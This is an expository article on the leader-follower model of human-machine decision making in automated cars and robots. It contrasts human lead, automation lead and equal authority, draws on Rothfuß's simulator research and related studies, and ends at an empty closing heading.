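# The leader-follower model of human-machine decision making and its drawbacks

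## What the leader-follower model is

In the leader-follower model, either the person or the machine has the authority to decide, and the other carries out the decision or at most advises. Engineers use the model in driver assistance, in the remote control of robots and in machines that handle objects together with people. In most of these systems, the human leads.

Suppose a highly automated car is driving through a city. It steers, brakes and keeps its distance without help, and the person in the driver's seat only decides which way to go at each intersection. At the next one, the driver sees that a bus is blocking the road to the left and the road to the right is clear, so the driver wants to turn right. The car's automation, meaning the software that makes its decisions, receives traffic data from other vehicles that show a long queue two blocks along the road to the right, so it calculates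 that turning left is better. The driver cannot see the queue, and the automation may have outdated information about the bus. Both are trying to make the shortest trip, but the car can take only one of the two roads.

The car's route depends on which arrangement the designers built in. Under human lead, the driver makes the final decision and the car turns right. The automation may recommend a left turn on a display, but it cannot act on that recommendation. Under automation lead, the car turns left even if the driver disagrees. Both arrangements are forms of the leader-follower model. The main alternative is equal authority, in which neither partner can overrule the other and the two must agree before the car enters the intersection.

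For his doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making*, Rothfuß (2022) placed drivers at simulated intersections of this kind. He is a critic of the model, and he designed two automations with equal authority and tested them against it. In his description, the follower may tell the leader its preference but can enforce it only when the leader is absent.

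### Authority and ability

Rothfuß defines authority as the extent of a partner's permission or right in the interaction. Authority ranks the partners, so the actions of a lower-ranked partner take effect only when the higher-ranked one has broken down or has already reached its goal. Ability is how far a partner can do a given task without help. This definition leaves out the quality of the result, which matters a great deal for decisions, because almost anyone can pick a turn but picking a good one is difficult.

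A partner can have much authority and little ability, or the reverse, because the two have different sources. Authority comes from law, custom or the designers. Ability comes from sensors, data, experience and attention, and it can change within seconds while authority stays the same. Under human lead, a driver who has spent the last minute looking at a phone keeps full authority but has little ability to judge the intersection. An automation with live traffic data for the whole city may be better able to choose the route but have no authority to do so. Under automation lead, dirt on a camera impairs the automation's ability to detect nearby traffic without reducing its authority.

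Ordinary cars already have both arrangements. By law, the driver usually ranks above the assistance systems, but electronic stability control, which intervenes when a car starts to skid, ranks above the driver.

Authority and ability influence each other. A machine's ability limits its authority, because designers will not let it perform tasks it cannot do. Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues, writing about highly automated vehicles, count transitions in authority among the key design challenges, including transitions that begin with a change in what the human or the machine can do. But greater ability brings greater authority only if somebody grants it.

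Whether a conflict can arise also depends on how the abilities are spread. If the partners have complementary abilities, each does the part that the other cannot. If their abilities overlap, they can split the work, or each can do the whole task and they can then compare results. Rothfuß takes this classification from earlier work by Schmidt, who called the last form "debative". The intersection example is debative because the driver and the automation can each choose a turn alone. They have chosen different turns, so something has to determine which choice counts.

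### The range from human lead to automation lead

Rothfuß arranges the possible distributions of authority along a line, with the human as leader at one end, the automation as leader at the other and equal authority in the middle. Decision support, in which the automation proposes options and the human chooses, is at the human end. When authority shifts, the lead moves along the line according to a set rule. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) favours this kind of context-dependent leadership for automated driving. The literature also describes the same contrast structurally, as vertical or horizontal cooperation. In vertical cooperation, as *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) explains, the higher-level agent supervises the process, has the authority and is responsible for the decisions. In horizontal cooperation, the agents act at the same level and neither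 has authority over the other.

The Karlsruhe researchers call the midpoint "emancipated" cooperation and define it as an equal right to act. This equality has two limits. First, the human can still switch the machine off. Rothfuß makes this exception explicitly, and *Human-machine Symbiosis* (Inga, Ruess et al., 2021), a paper partly from the same Karlsruhe institute, makes it too. Second, a car reaches the intersection whether or not its two decision makers have agreed, and one choice then has to take effect. If they haven't agreed by then, Rothfuß's two designs fall back on a rule borrowed from the leader-follower model: in one the human's choice prevails, and in the other the automation's does. He concedes that equal authority is impossible when the partners cannot agree, and adds that the same is true of two humans or two machines.

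### The four levels of a driving task

A driver and a car can disagree about turns, how wide to swing through a curve, or how hard to brake. Rothfuß distinguishes these disagreements using what he calls the butterfly model, named after the shape of its diagram. The human forms one wing, the automation forms the other, and the vehicle sits between them. Both wings have the same four levels.

- On the decomposition level a partner breaks the trip from A to B into the manoeuvres that are possible, such as turning left, turning right or overtaking.
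- On the decision level the partner chooses one of them, for instance the left turn because it promises the shortest travel time. The choice has to fall before the current manoeuvre ends, and a marked change in the traffic reopens it.
- On the trajectory level the partner plans the exact path of the left turn, with a safe distance from the bus.
- On the action level the partner works the steering wheel and pedals so that the car follows the path.

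The outcome of each level becomes a requirement for the level below, and success or failure is reported back up. The two partners may have different goals on any level. An interface can also connect them directly on any level. For example, a steering wheel that both can turn connects them on the action level, and a touchscreen with arrows for the available turns connects them on the decision level. Rothfuß objects that nobody has shown the layers in earlier layered models to exist, and he offers his own model only as a taxonomy for sorting research, not as a claim about how drivers think.

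Leader-follower arrangements also occur below the decision level. *Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning* (2024) applies the label to three earlier systems for automated driving. In one, the automation uses the human's desired path as its reference, so the human leads. Another adds its own force when the human drives unsafely.

On the action level, authority can even be a number. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, describe a common way of combining the two partners' steering:

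u_s = λu_h + (1 − λ)u_c

Here u_h is the driver's input, u_c is the automation's input and u_s is the combined input the vehicle receives. The weight λ ranges from 0, where the automation has full control, to 1, where the driver does. At λ = 0.7, the driver's input makes up 70% of the combined input. Designers can fix the weight or let it change continuously during the drive.

Turns cannot be blended in this way, because a car cannot carry out 70 per cent of a right turn and 30 per cent of a left turn. A disagreement on the decision level has to end in one option, so authority there is the right to make the final choice. This is why the leader-follower model has its strongest effect on this level.

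Rothfuß has three further reasons for studying the choice of manoeuvre. Automation is taking over the trajectory and action levels, but driver and car still have to agree on the manoeuvre. He also expects, but has not shown, that taking part in this choice could keep drivers aware enough of the traffic to supervise the rest of the driving. Finally, equal authority had already brought benefits on the lower levels, but hardly anyone had tried it for decisions. His simulator separates decisions from those lower levels by leaving the steering wheel and pedals unused, so the driver acts only by touching a screen.

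### Levels of automation are a different measure

Engineers often describe automated systems by their level of automation, which is how much the machine does without human help at a given time. This is easy to confuse with the distribution of authority, which determines whose choice prevails. The car at the intersection has a high level of automation because it does all the driving, but the driver can still lead by picking every turn.

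The difference is clearer in the remotely operated robot described in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021). The robot has two levels of automation and two ways of switching between them. In the first, only the operator can switch, by pressing a button on a joypad. In the second, either the operator or the robot's software can switch at any moment. The levels of automation are the same in both cases, but the authority to switch between them is different.

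Part of the confusion comes from the scales used to describe levels of automation. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces a widely used one with ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the option before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards, at level 8 it does so only on request, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the human. Cummings observes that a scale like this is mostly about who has the authority to make the final decision, and much less about how the two might work together. Every level gives that decision to either the human or the computer, so none requires them to agree. Cummings also reports the complaint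 that such scales focus on dividing up roles and neglect collaboration, but defends them as a language in which designers can at least discuss their options.

The distinction also matters for software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a more autonomous agent should still respect the limits its user has chosen. In the terms used for cars, raising the level of automation should not reduce the human's authority.

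### Where the term comes from

The terms "leader" and "follower" are used primarily in teleoperation, in which a person guides a machine from a distance. Inga and colleagues describe it as a widely used approach in which the human always leads. Engineers long called the arrangement "master-slave", a name Rothfuß treats as equivalent but avoids because of its historical associations.

Researchers also speak of leading and following when a person and a robot handle the same object. In an experiment by Thobbi and colleagues, which Rothfuß reviews, a robot and a person lifted a table together. One of the robot's controllers reacted to the person's movement, which made the robot a follower. The other predicted the movement and acted ahead of it, so the robot could take part of the lead. A follower in simple teleoperation has no plan of its own and can only obey, whereas the table-lifting robot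 has a prediction that may be right or wrong.

By the time the leader-follower model was applied to decisions, the follower had become a partner with its own ranking of the options. Designers developed "conduct-by-wire" vehicles, in which the driver chooses manoeuvres on an interface and the vehicle does the steering. Some of these interfaces mark the option the automation prefers, but the driver can pick another. Rothfuß finds that only a few cooperative systems deal with decisions during a task, and that the great majority of those make the human the sole decision maker, sometimes without stating this as a design choice.

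The main criticism of the model is that the leader can disregard information only the follower has. Rothfuß argues that the pair may then make a worse decision than they could have made together, whether the human or the automation leads.

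## How a decision is made when one side leads

A decision under the leader-follower model goes through the same steps whichever partner leads. Each partner observes the traffic and ranks the available turns, the follower may signal its ranking, and the vehicle carries out the leader's choice. Designs vary in how the follower can signal and how much effort the leader needs to overrule it.

Partners who could share everything they know would not need a rule for disagreements. Rothfuß describes this as a limiting case, in which both partners have the same goal, the same information and the same skill in using it. They will pick the same option, so it makes no difference who has the authority. His example is a navigation system that shows the travel time of every route to a driver who has no information to add. He considers the case highly unlikely in practice, because traffic situations are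 complex and people can absorb only a limited amount of information.

The follower therefore has to condense its view into a signal. An explicit interface, such as a touchscreen, can transmit a lot of information in symbols that need no interpretation, but engineers have to build it for the purpose. The partners can also communicate through the machine they are both operating, for instance when the driver feels the steering wheel pull to one side. This physical channel already exists and feels natural, but it transmits little information, and the driver has to work out what the pull means.

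### Human lead without advice

In the simplest variant, the automation has no way to signal a preference. At the intersection with the bus, it plans and steers the right turn the driver has selected, but its data about the queue do not affect the choice. Any disagreement goes undetected because only the driver states a choice.

Many ordinary cars divide the work this way. Wang and colleagues describe it as task-level shared control, in which the driver assigns a subtask to the automation and keeps the rest. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the driver switches the system on and continues to steer while it controls the speed. The system then follows its own algorithms, but the driver decides whether to use it. Rothfuß found in his review that designers of human-led systems rarely include a mathematical model of how the human decides. They have little need for one if the automation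 only has to recognise a command.

### Decision support

Under decision support, the driver sees the automation's ranking. Engineers developed conduct-by-wire vehicles of this kind from about 2010, first with touchscreens and head-up displays and later with a system that recognised the driver's gestures. At the intersection, a highlighted left arrow would show the driver that the automation ranked the left turn higher, but not necessarily why.

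Rothfuß reports that experiments published in 2014 and 2015 found better joint performance, lower driver workload and greater acceptance. Walch and colleagues later gave the automation's recommendation more weight by making it the default, which the driver could approve or replace on a touchpad. Their participants reported high usability and satisfaction. These ratings suggest that people like the interface, but they do not measure whether drivers chose the better manoeuvre.

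In 2014, Baltzer and colleagues introduced a method they named arbitration. The driver and the automation communicate mainly through controls that both can move, and a separate piece of software for each level of the driving task mediates between them. The automation proposes an action, and the driver can stop it before the car carries it out. If the driver does nothing, the automation can treat this as approval. In emergencies, the system first warns the driver and finally disconnects the controls to bring the car to a safe state. According to Rothfuß, experiments confirmed that the concept worked.

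Treating silence as approval can change who makes the decision. On the ten-level scale that Cummings reproduces, a car that waits for approval is at level 5, while one that goes ahead unless the driver objects is close to level 6. If the car at the intersection signals a left turn with a slight pull on the wheel, a driver who has noticed the bus can stop the turn. If the driver is looking at a phone, the car turns left, and the automation has in effect made the decision even though the driver had the authority throughout.

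*Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations* (Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues, 2016) compares arbitration to a fast negotiation and contrasts it with a switch that simply selects the human's plan or the automation's. In their account, when an obstacle appears ahead, the driver sees it, the sensors detect it, and each partner forms its own picture of the situation. The partners use these pictures to identify feasible actions, such as braking or swerving, and then have to settle on the one that best fits their common goals. The result becomes experience for later decisions. Altendorf and colleagues want both partners to be fully capable of driving alone, so that neither depends on the other for the difficult parts.

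Rothfuß classifies arbitration as decision support, despite the comparison with negotiation. Outside an emergency, the driver can reject any proposal, so the automation cannot impose a better option.

Some support systems base their advice on the option a person is likely to choose, rather than ranking the options independently. Suehiro and colleagues (2019) built an aid for merging into a lane of moving traffic, where the driver has to choose a gap between two cars. The aid uses a model of how drivers choose gaps to predict which one the driver will take, then recommends a speed that fits. In the experiment, it appeared to reduce drivers' cognitive load and make the decision easier. But because the aid starts from the driver's likely choice, it doesn't assess whether another gap would be better.

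Weßel and colleagues (2019) let drivers set limits on the automation's influence in advance. Under their concept of "self-determined nudging", the system nudges drivers only in situations they have authorised and only towards values they have approved. For example, a driver who wants to save fuel could accept nudges towards the more economical route but not towards the faster one.

### Support through the steering wheel

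When an obstacle appears a second or two ahead, a driver has no time to read a display. *Reducing Steering Wheel Stiffness is beneficial in Supporting Evasive Maneuvers* (Della Penna, van Paassen and colleagues, 2010) describes decision support designed for this situation that works entirely through the steering wheel.

Earlier guidance systems from the same group in Delft pulled the wheel towards one best steering angle, and the driver could follow or resist the pull. This works in a curve, where there is one sensible path, but an obstacle in the middle of the road leaves two, one on each side. If the wheel pulled to the left, the automation would influence the choice of side. The Delft group wanted the human to make that choice, partly because of liability.

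Their solution was to make it easier to leave the straight path without favouring either side. Near the centre, a steering wheel resists the driver with a torque of roughly

T = kθ

where θ is the steering angle and k is the stiffness. In normal driving k is positive, so the wheel returns to the centre when the driver lets go. As the obstacle approaches, the system lowers k, and the driver needs less force to steer either way. In extreme cases k becomes negative, and the wheel pushes away from the centre as soon as the driver begins to turn it. Once the wheel reaches the angle for a safe path on that side, the stiffness holds it there and helps the driver not to overshoot. The system adjusts these forces continuously to the time left for choosing, and also takes into account the car's speed, heading and position.

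The automation also uses the lower stiffness to signal how critical the situation is, which drivers can feel when they start to steer. A driver who insists on going straight can still do so but has to hold the wheel more firmly, so the human keeps the authority even when k is negative.

Della Penna and colleagues tested the design with ten people in a driving simulator in Delft. The drivers had to avoid an obstacle without leaving the road, and could pass it on either side. The obstacle appeared between one and six seconds before the car would have hit it. In the baseline condition, the drivers could see the obstacle but felt no supporting forces in the wheel. In the second condition, they could see the obstacle and feel the forces. In the third, they could only feel the forces, as if they had been looking elsewhere.

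With the support, crashes fell from 45 to 15 per cent, and response time fell from 500 to 250 milliseconds. Drivers also passed farther from the obstacle. The researchers suggest that drivers could react by reflex because they felt the change through their hands. Steering effort decreased in critical situations but rose slightly when drivers had more time. The researchers took this rise as a reason to plan better paths for the slower cases.

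These effects are large, but they come from a small group and a simplified task. Because both sides were equally safe, the experiment measured how quickly drivers chose and how well they carried out their choice. It did not test what happens when the automation has information that one side is worse, for example because a cyclist is hidden behind the obstacle. The design also has no way to signal this, because it supports both sides equally.

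Designers of systems that do pull towards one path must decide how hard the system should pull. In *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018) call the stiffness around the automation's desired steering angle the level of haptic authority. This "authority" is a physical quantity and doesn't give the automation the right to make the final choice. Previous research had found that a high level improves driving performance, but that driver and automation push against each other with greater force and drivers accept the system less. Most systems keep the level constant, but Zwaan and colleagues developed two algorithms that adapt it.

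### Shifting authority

Much of the work on shifting authority concerns robots that move an object together with a person, where force serves both to move the object and to communicate.

Mörtl and colleagues (2012) had a robot compare its own force on the object with the person's. The robot contributed gradually more when the forces pointed the same way and less when they diverged. Suppose a person and this robot are carrying a table around a pillar, and the robot plans to pass on the left. If the person also pulls left, the robot takes on more of the work and comes to lead the movement. If the person pulls right, the robot applies less force and the table goes right.

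Rothfuß reports that joint performance improved by objective measures in the experiments, but that participants could not easily understand how the robot adapted its force. A later version based the adaptation on an estimate of the person's intention, with similar results. In 2015 the researchers added a statistical model of human movement, which let the robot behave more dominantly or submissively depending on the risk of the action and how uncertain its prediction was. This version was more helpful and reduced the person's effort.

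The table-lifting robot in Thobbi's experiment also used its confidence in predicting the person's next movement. When it was confident, it switched from reacting to acting ahead, and the pair performed better. Corredor and colleagues (2014) applied a similar rule to remote control. Their system increased or decreased its assisting force depending on whether that force agreed with the operator's. The stated aim was to leave the operator in the lead.

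Under the force-agreement rule, the robot gains the lead only while it is already moving the way the person wants. Its lead therefore affects who does the work, but not which way the table goes. As soon as the partners disagree about the direction, the lead returns to the person. Rothfuß also concludes that the human remains the final decision maker in this whole group of designs, because the automation yields when the human opposes its decision.

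The H-mode for highly automated vehicles is based on a comparison with a horse and rider, which Flemisch and colleagues proposed in 2003. A rider can hold the reins loosely and let the horse find its way, or tighten them to direct it closely. Similarly, in the driving system that Altendorf and colleagues described in 2016, the driver tightens their grip on the steering wheel to reduce the level of automation. The driver can also raise or lower the level with a button. The system itself changes the level only in an emergency.

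At the intersection, a driver in such a car could barely touch the wheel while the automation prepared a left turn, then see the bus and grip the wheel. The automation would then do less of the driving, and the driver could turn right. Mostly the level of automation changes during the drive, and the driver keeps the right to change it.

Designers could also make the lead depend on the driver's attention. Rothfuß describes a car that measures how distracted the driver is, chooses the manoeuvre while the driver is distracted and returns the choice afterwards. This would help when the driver is looking at a phone, but not when an attentive driver cannot see the queue two blocks away. The car would hand back the choice as soon as the driver looked up, even if its data supported a different turn. To assign each decision to whichever was better informed, the car would need a reliable measure of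 whether the driver or the automation was likely to choose better.

Even a system that gives both partners an equal right to act can favour the human. In a design by Owan and colleagues (2017), an operator and a robot's software can each start a change in the robot's level of automation. If they disagree, the software drops its request or its resistance after a fixed time, so an operator who holds out long enough always gets their way. Rothfuß still classes the design as equal authority.

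### Automation lead

When the automation leads, the human and the machine swap roles. The driver at the intersection may be able to recommend a right turn by touching the right arrow, but the car can still turn left and meet the bus.

Designers rarely give the automation the lead in decisions of this kind. Electronic stability control can override the driver but does not choose where the car goes. A clearer example is the remotely operated robot of Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues (2020), in which the automation makes the final choice of direction. The operator steers the robot through a brain-computer interface, which translates measured brain activity into a direction (left, right or straight ahead). When the robot detects an obstacle, the system increases the mental effort needed to steer towards it.

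This arrangement exists because the interface is slow. The robot may reach the obstacle before the system has recognised the operator's intention. The operator might choose better if the robot stood still, but cannot communicate the choice in time. In the study, adding feedback about obstacles improved the operation of the robot. The study compared the same robot with and without this feedback, so the result supports the way the automation signals to the human but does not show whether the automation should lead.

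When a car merges into traffic, either the driver or the machine can choose the gap. Suehiro's aid recommends a speed but leaves the choice of gap to the driver. *Human-Like Decision Making for Automatic Lane Changes at Congested Highway On-Ramp* (Woo, Nishimura and Iwasa, 2026) describes a system that selects the gap and changes lanes without input from the driver.

Authority can also depend on how the engineers connect the controls. Wang and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect shared control. In the direct form, driver and automation turn the same steering wheel, whose position directly steers the vehicle, so a driver who disagrees can push harder. In the indirect form, the steering wheel has no mechanical link to the front wheels. Software estimates the steering angle the driver wants, combines it with the automation's plan and sends the result to the front wheels. The effect of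 pushing harder then depends on how the programmers chose to combine the two inputs, and that choice determines who prevails in a disagreement.

### Leading without giving orders

In most of the systems above, the leader can impose a choice through a button, a screen or greater force. Some researchers use "leader" and "follower" more loosely, for partners who mainly predict each other's actions.

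In *Follow My Lead*, Weiss and Gerdes (2023) modelled a driver-assistance system at Stanford University on partner dancing. A leading dancer signals the next step through a shift of weight or a slight pressure rather than announcing it, and the partner completes the movement. Likewise, the driver does not need to select a lane change on a screen. The system calculates plans for different manoeuvres by solving several optimisation problems in parallel, infers which manoeuvre the driver intends, and shares the steering, throttle and brakes with the driver to carry it out.

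Weiss and Gerdes tested the system in lane changes and overtaking. Drivers could guide it through sequences of manoeuvres, and it supported them in both steering and speed. The human leads in this system, although the automation plans ahead and does part of the driving. Its weak point is inferring what the driver intends. If the system mistook a small correction for the start of a lane change, it would help with a manoeuvre the driver had not chosen.

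Inferring a goal before helping is an older idea. Fern and colleagues (2007) built software that estimated a person's goal from their actions in a simulated environment, then chose actions to help them reach it. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing actions when an important fact is hidden, in this case the person's goal. The assistance substantially reduced people's effort.

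In these systems the follower anticipates the leader, but in a Stackelberg game the leader chooses its action by anticipating how the follower will respond. The leader commits to an action first, and the follower observes it and then picks whatever action is best for itself. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets in which one firm sets its output first and the others respond.

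Let a be the leader's action and b the follower's. Each partner has a cost that depends on both actions, J_L for the leader and J_F for the follower, and each tries to make its own cost as small as possible. The solution takes two stages, which one calculates in reverse order. The lower stage finds the follower's best response to every action the leader might take:

r(a) = arg min_b J_F(a, b)

The expression "arg min" stands for the action that gives the lowest cost. The upper stage then finds the leader's best action, given that the follower will respond in this way:

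a_S = arg min_a J_L(a, r(a))

A simple steering problem shows what the leader gains. A driver wants to move the car 1 metre to the left of the lane's centre to leave more room for parked cars, while the automation's target is the centre. Let h be the distance in metres that the driver's steering would move the car to the left if the automation did nothing, and c the same distance for the automation's steering alone. Together they move the car by h + c. The driver minimises (h + c − 1)² + h² and the automation minimises (h + c)² + c², where the first term penalises distance from the target and the second penalises steering effort.

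For any h, the automation's best response is c = −h/2, which cancels half of the driver's steering. A driver who expects this chooses h = 0.4, which minimises the driver's cost, (h/2 − 1)² + h². The automation responds with −0.2, the car moves 0.2 metres and the driver's cost is 0.80. A driver who ignored the automation's response would choose h = 0.5 and have a cost of about 0.81. If both chose at the same time, each making the best reply to the other, the driver would steer by 0.67 and the automation by −0.33, and the driver's cost would be 0.89.

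The driver gets the lower cost only by sticking to the choice. Once the automation has settled on −0.2, the driver could reduce the cost to 0.72 by steering harder, at h = 0.6. But the automation would then respond to the new steering, and repeated adjustments by both would take them towards the outcome at 0.89. A Stackelberg leader therefore has to commit to an action, and also has to know the follower's costs. An automation that leads needs an accurate model of the driver, but people differ in how much effort they will make and what they are trying to achieve.

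A Stackelberg leader has much less power than a leader with authority over the follower. If the driver in the example had the right to switch the automation off, they could steer by 0.5, move the car half a metre and have a cost of 0.50. If they had the right to give it orders, they could have it move the car the full metre and have a cost of zero. A Stackelberg leader can do neither, so the follower remains free to pursue its own target and even to steer the other way. The leader's only advantage is that it commits first and can predict the follower's response.

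The driver and the automation in the same car can therefore each be the leader under one of the two meanings. The automation could commit to a steering input that anticipates the driver's correction, which would make it the Stackelberg leader, while the driver kept the right to switch it off.

Wang and colleagues describe two ways to design strategies for shared steering. One uses game theory, and the other sets rules in advance from prior knowledge, for instance for the weight λ that blends the driver's and the automation's inputs. They write the automation's general problem as finding the input that minimises a cost function, which may depend on what the driver does. If the driver commits first, the automation is the follower, and its problem is the lower stage of a Stackelberg game.

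The leader-follower game suits steering because both partners can keep acting on the same wheel. At the intersection, however, once a driver with authority selects the right turn, the automation can no longer choose the road. It can still choose how to take the turn, but the car is already heading towards the queue.

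## Why the human is usually put in the lead

According to Rothfuß, designers put the human in the lead because the automation is then simpler to design, it is clear who is liable, and people find the system more comfortable. Other researchers add that people who keep making decisions stay aware of the situation, and that machines lack the judgement to have the final say.

### Simplicity, liability and acceptance

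Putting the human in the lead simplifies the design because the automation can carry out the driver's command without a model of human behaviour. A car with equal authority would have to detect a disagreement, signal its preferred action, estimate whether the driver is likely to give way, and reach an agreement before entering the intersection. Engineers would have to build and test a model of how people make concessions.

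But putting the automation in the lead is just as simple, because a car that ignores the driver's preference doesn't need a model of the driver either. Simplicity is therefore a reason to give one partner all the authority, but it doesn't explain why that partner should be the human. A human-led design also becomes less simple as the automation does more of the driving. A driver who only picks turns can easily stop paying attention, so engineers have to add systems that monitor the driver, warn them, and stop the car if they don't respond.

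Liability is a more specific reason to put the human in the lead. If the driver makes every decision, the driver is clearly responsible for what the car does, and no court has to work out how the driver and the car reached a decision together. Rothfuß mentions this advantage but leaves liability out of his research, which he describes as technically oriented.

Putting the human in the lead makes it easy to assign liability, but the person held responsible may have had no real chance to make the decision or prevent the accident. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider an accident in which the operator had almost no time to act, and suggest that it may be unwise to blame the operator just because they had all the authority.

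The third reason is that a car that keeps disagreeing with its driver could be disruptive. According to Rothfuß, designers therefore try to reduce conflicts to zero. But an automation that never disagrees cannot warn the driver about the queue, so it avoids some conflicts by withholding information. Experiments are needed to tell whether drivers prefer to lead, and this report later gives drivers' ratings of Rothfuß's own designs. Earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues suggest that acceptance depends on whether the automation acts for drivers or stops them from acting.

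### Staying in the loop

People who only supervise an automated system often cannot react properly when its performance drops. Researchers call this the "out-of-the-loop" performance problem. The supervisor lacks situation awareness. Inagaki and Sheridan, following the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divide situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the critical facts, understanding what they mean for one's goal, and foreseeing what will happen next.

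A driver approaching the bus can fail at any of these levels. A driver looking at a phone does not see the bus. Another sees it but wrongly assumes it is about to move. A third understands the road is blocked but does not know how the car's automation behaves near an obstacle, so fails to predict that the car will stop in the middle of the intersection. Even a driver with perfect awareness may have too little time to act.

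In the early 1980s, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this and related problems as the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but they still expect a person to take over when the automation fails. Because the automation normally does the work, the person has had little practice by then, and the situation is often unusually difficult. Asking the person to watch the automation does not solve the problem, because people find it hard to stay attentive when almost nothing happens.

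Better automation can make this worse. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations' approval rules for cars that assist with steering and speed, warns that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less. It requires cars to monitor whether drivers have their hands on the wheel or their eyes on the road, but acknowledges that such monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is thinking about something else.

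Letting the driver choose each manoeuvre could help because the driver has to look at the traffic first. Rothfuß expects this benefit but has not shown it. But the effect could be short-lived, since a driver who picks a turn every minute may still look away in between.

The argument supports involving the human in decisions, so it counts against automation lead. It does not favour human lead over equal authority, because under equal authority the driver also has to look at the road, form a preference and decide whether to insist on it. Rothfuß uses the argument to justify research on cooperative decisions.

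### Human-centred automation

The principle that a human should have the final say became influential in aviation. Charles Billings set it out in a 1997 book on cockpit automation, calling it "human-centred automation". In Inagaki and Sheridan's summary, people are responsible for the safety of the system and must therefore be in command. The automation may warn the pilot or carry out orders, but it may not take control unless told to.

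Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) defend the principle in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, a review of systems that help people move a cursor, a robotic arm or a weakened limb, often by interpreting signals from the brain or muscles. They argue that the human should lead because autonomous systems often lack common sense and a detailed understanding of human values. The user should set the goals, make the strategic decisions and monitor the system, but does not need to control every movement. Keeping the human in the lead also preserves accountability and the user's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions.

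This argument is strongest when the right answer depends on what the user wants. If someone with paralysis wants a robotic arm to pick up the cup rather than the glass, the robot cannot know better. At the intersection, however, both partners want the shortest trip and disagree about which road offers it. The answer depends on facts such as whether there is a queue two blocks away. The driver's wishes would matter if the driver preferred a slower but quieter road.

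*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) turns the principle into a design rule called "Defer to People". Users are responsible for what the system does, so they must be able to take full control of it. Designers should also prevent the automation from influencing the user's judgement too strongly, and help users reject its output when it is wrong.

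One example is the Boeing 737 Max. In two crashes that killed 346 people, its automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to regain control. The crashes show how dangerous automation can be when it is wrong and people cannot overrule it. But whether the human should win every disagreement also depends on how often the automation is right and the human is wrong.

Jalaeian and colleagues add a related rule that a system must leave people enough time to monitor it, because people who are too busy to intervene will still be responsible for automated actions they cannot control. An override therefore protects people only if they notice an error and can act on it.

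Jalaeian and colleagues based their 14 rules on a review of 120 articles and revised them after feedback from two groups of practitioners, one of eight and one of thirteen. The practitioners used the rules to assess existing designs and commented on the wording, but did not test whether systems that follow the rules produce better decisions. The researchers say such tests are still needed.

The appeal to responsibility is also somewhat circular. Designers put the human in the lead to make the human clearly responsible, and Jalaeian and colleagues want the human to lead because the human is already responsible. If the law made manufacturers responsible for certain decisions, this argument would no longer support putting the human in charge of them.

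### When the human cannot act in time

Inagaki and Sheridan argue that the human should not always have the final authority. They consider a driver who does not react when the car ahead brakes sharply, and a driver who starts to change lanes while a faster car is approaching from behind in the next lane. They compare a car that may only warn the driver, as strict human lead requires, with one that acts by itself.

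In the braking case, the computer has to recognise both that the situation is unsafe and that the driver is not braking. Let d be the probability that it recognises an unsafe situation, n the probability that it recognises a driver's failure to brake, and w the probability that the driver brakes in time after a warning. If the computer's two kinds of error are independent, the probabilities of avoiding an accident are:

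with a warning: d × n × w

with automatic braking: d × n

Because w cannot exceed 1, automatic braking always prevents this accident at least as often as a warning does. If d is 0.95, n is 0.99 and w is 0.7, the warning prevents 66 per cent of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 94 per cent. The difference comes entirely from drivers who ignore the warning or react too late.

The computer can also mistake a safe situation for an unsafe one. If f is the probability of this error, a driver who has no reason to brake receives a needless warning in one design, or a needless emergency stop in the other, with the same probability, f × n. A needless warning annoys the driver and may reduce trust in the system, whereas a needless stop could cause a rear-end collision. Engineers can reduce f by letting the computer collect more data before it acts, but this suits automatic braking better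 because a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

These formulas give the probabilities for a single situation and leave out how often each kind of situation occurs. If drivers meet 1,000 safe situations for every unsafe one in which they fail to brake, an f of 0.01 would cause more than ten needless emergency stops for every accident prevented. The case for automatic braking therefore depends on a very low rate of false alarms.

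For the lane change, Inagaki and Sheridan compare a warning with two kinds of intervention. "Soft protection" makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can still change lanes by using more force. "Hard protection" temporarily ignores the driver's steering. It prevents the most accidents, but if the computer is wrong, the driver cannot make a lane change that would have been safe. Errors are also more likely here than in the braking case, because the computer has to infer the driver's intention early, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and drivers differ in which gaps they consider safe.

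Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested these interventions in a driving simulator in 2007 and 2008. Warnings did not prevent accidents well enough when drivers disregarded them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. False alarms cannot explain this reluctance, because the computer never made a mistake in these experiments. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

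Choosing a turn is usually different from these emergencies. The driver who wants to turn right has enough time to decide but does not know about the queue, so Inagaki and Sheridan's argument would not justify a car that overrides this choice. They do show that an exception to human lead can be reasonable when the human is too slow, and that the case for it depends on how reliably the machine can detect the danger.

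### Who should have the final decision?

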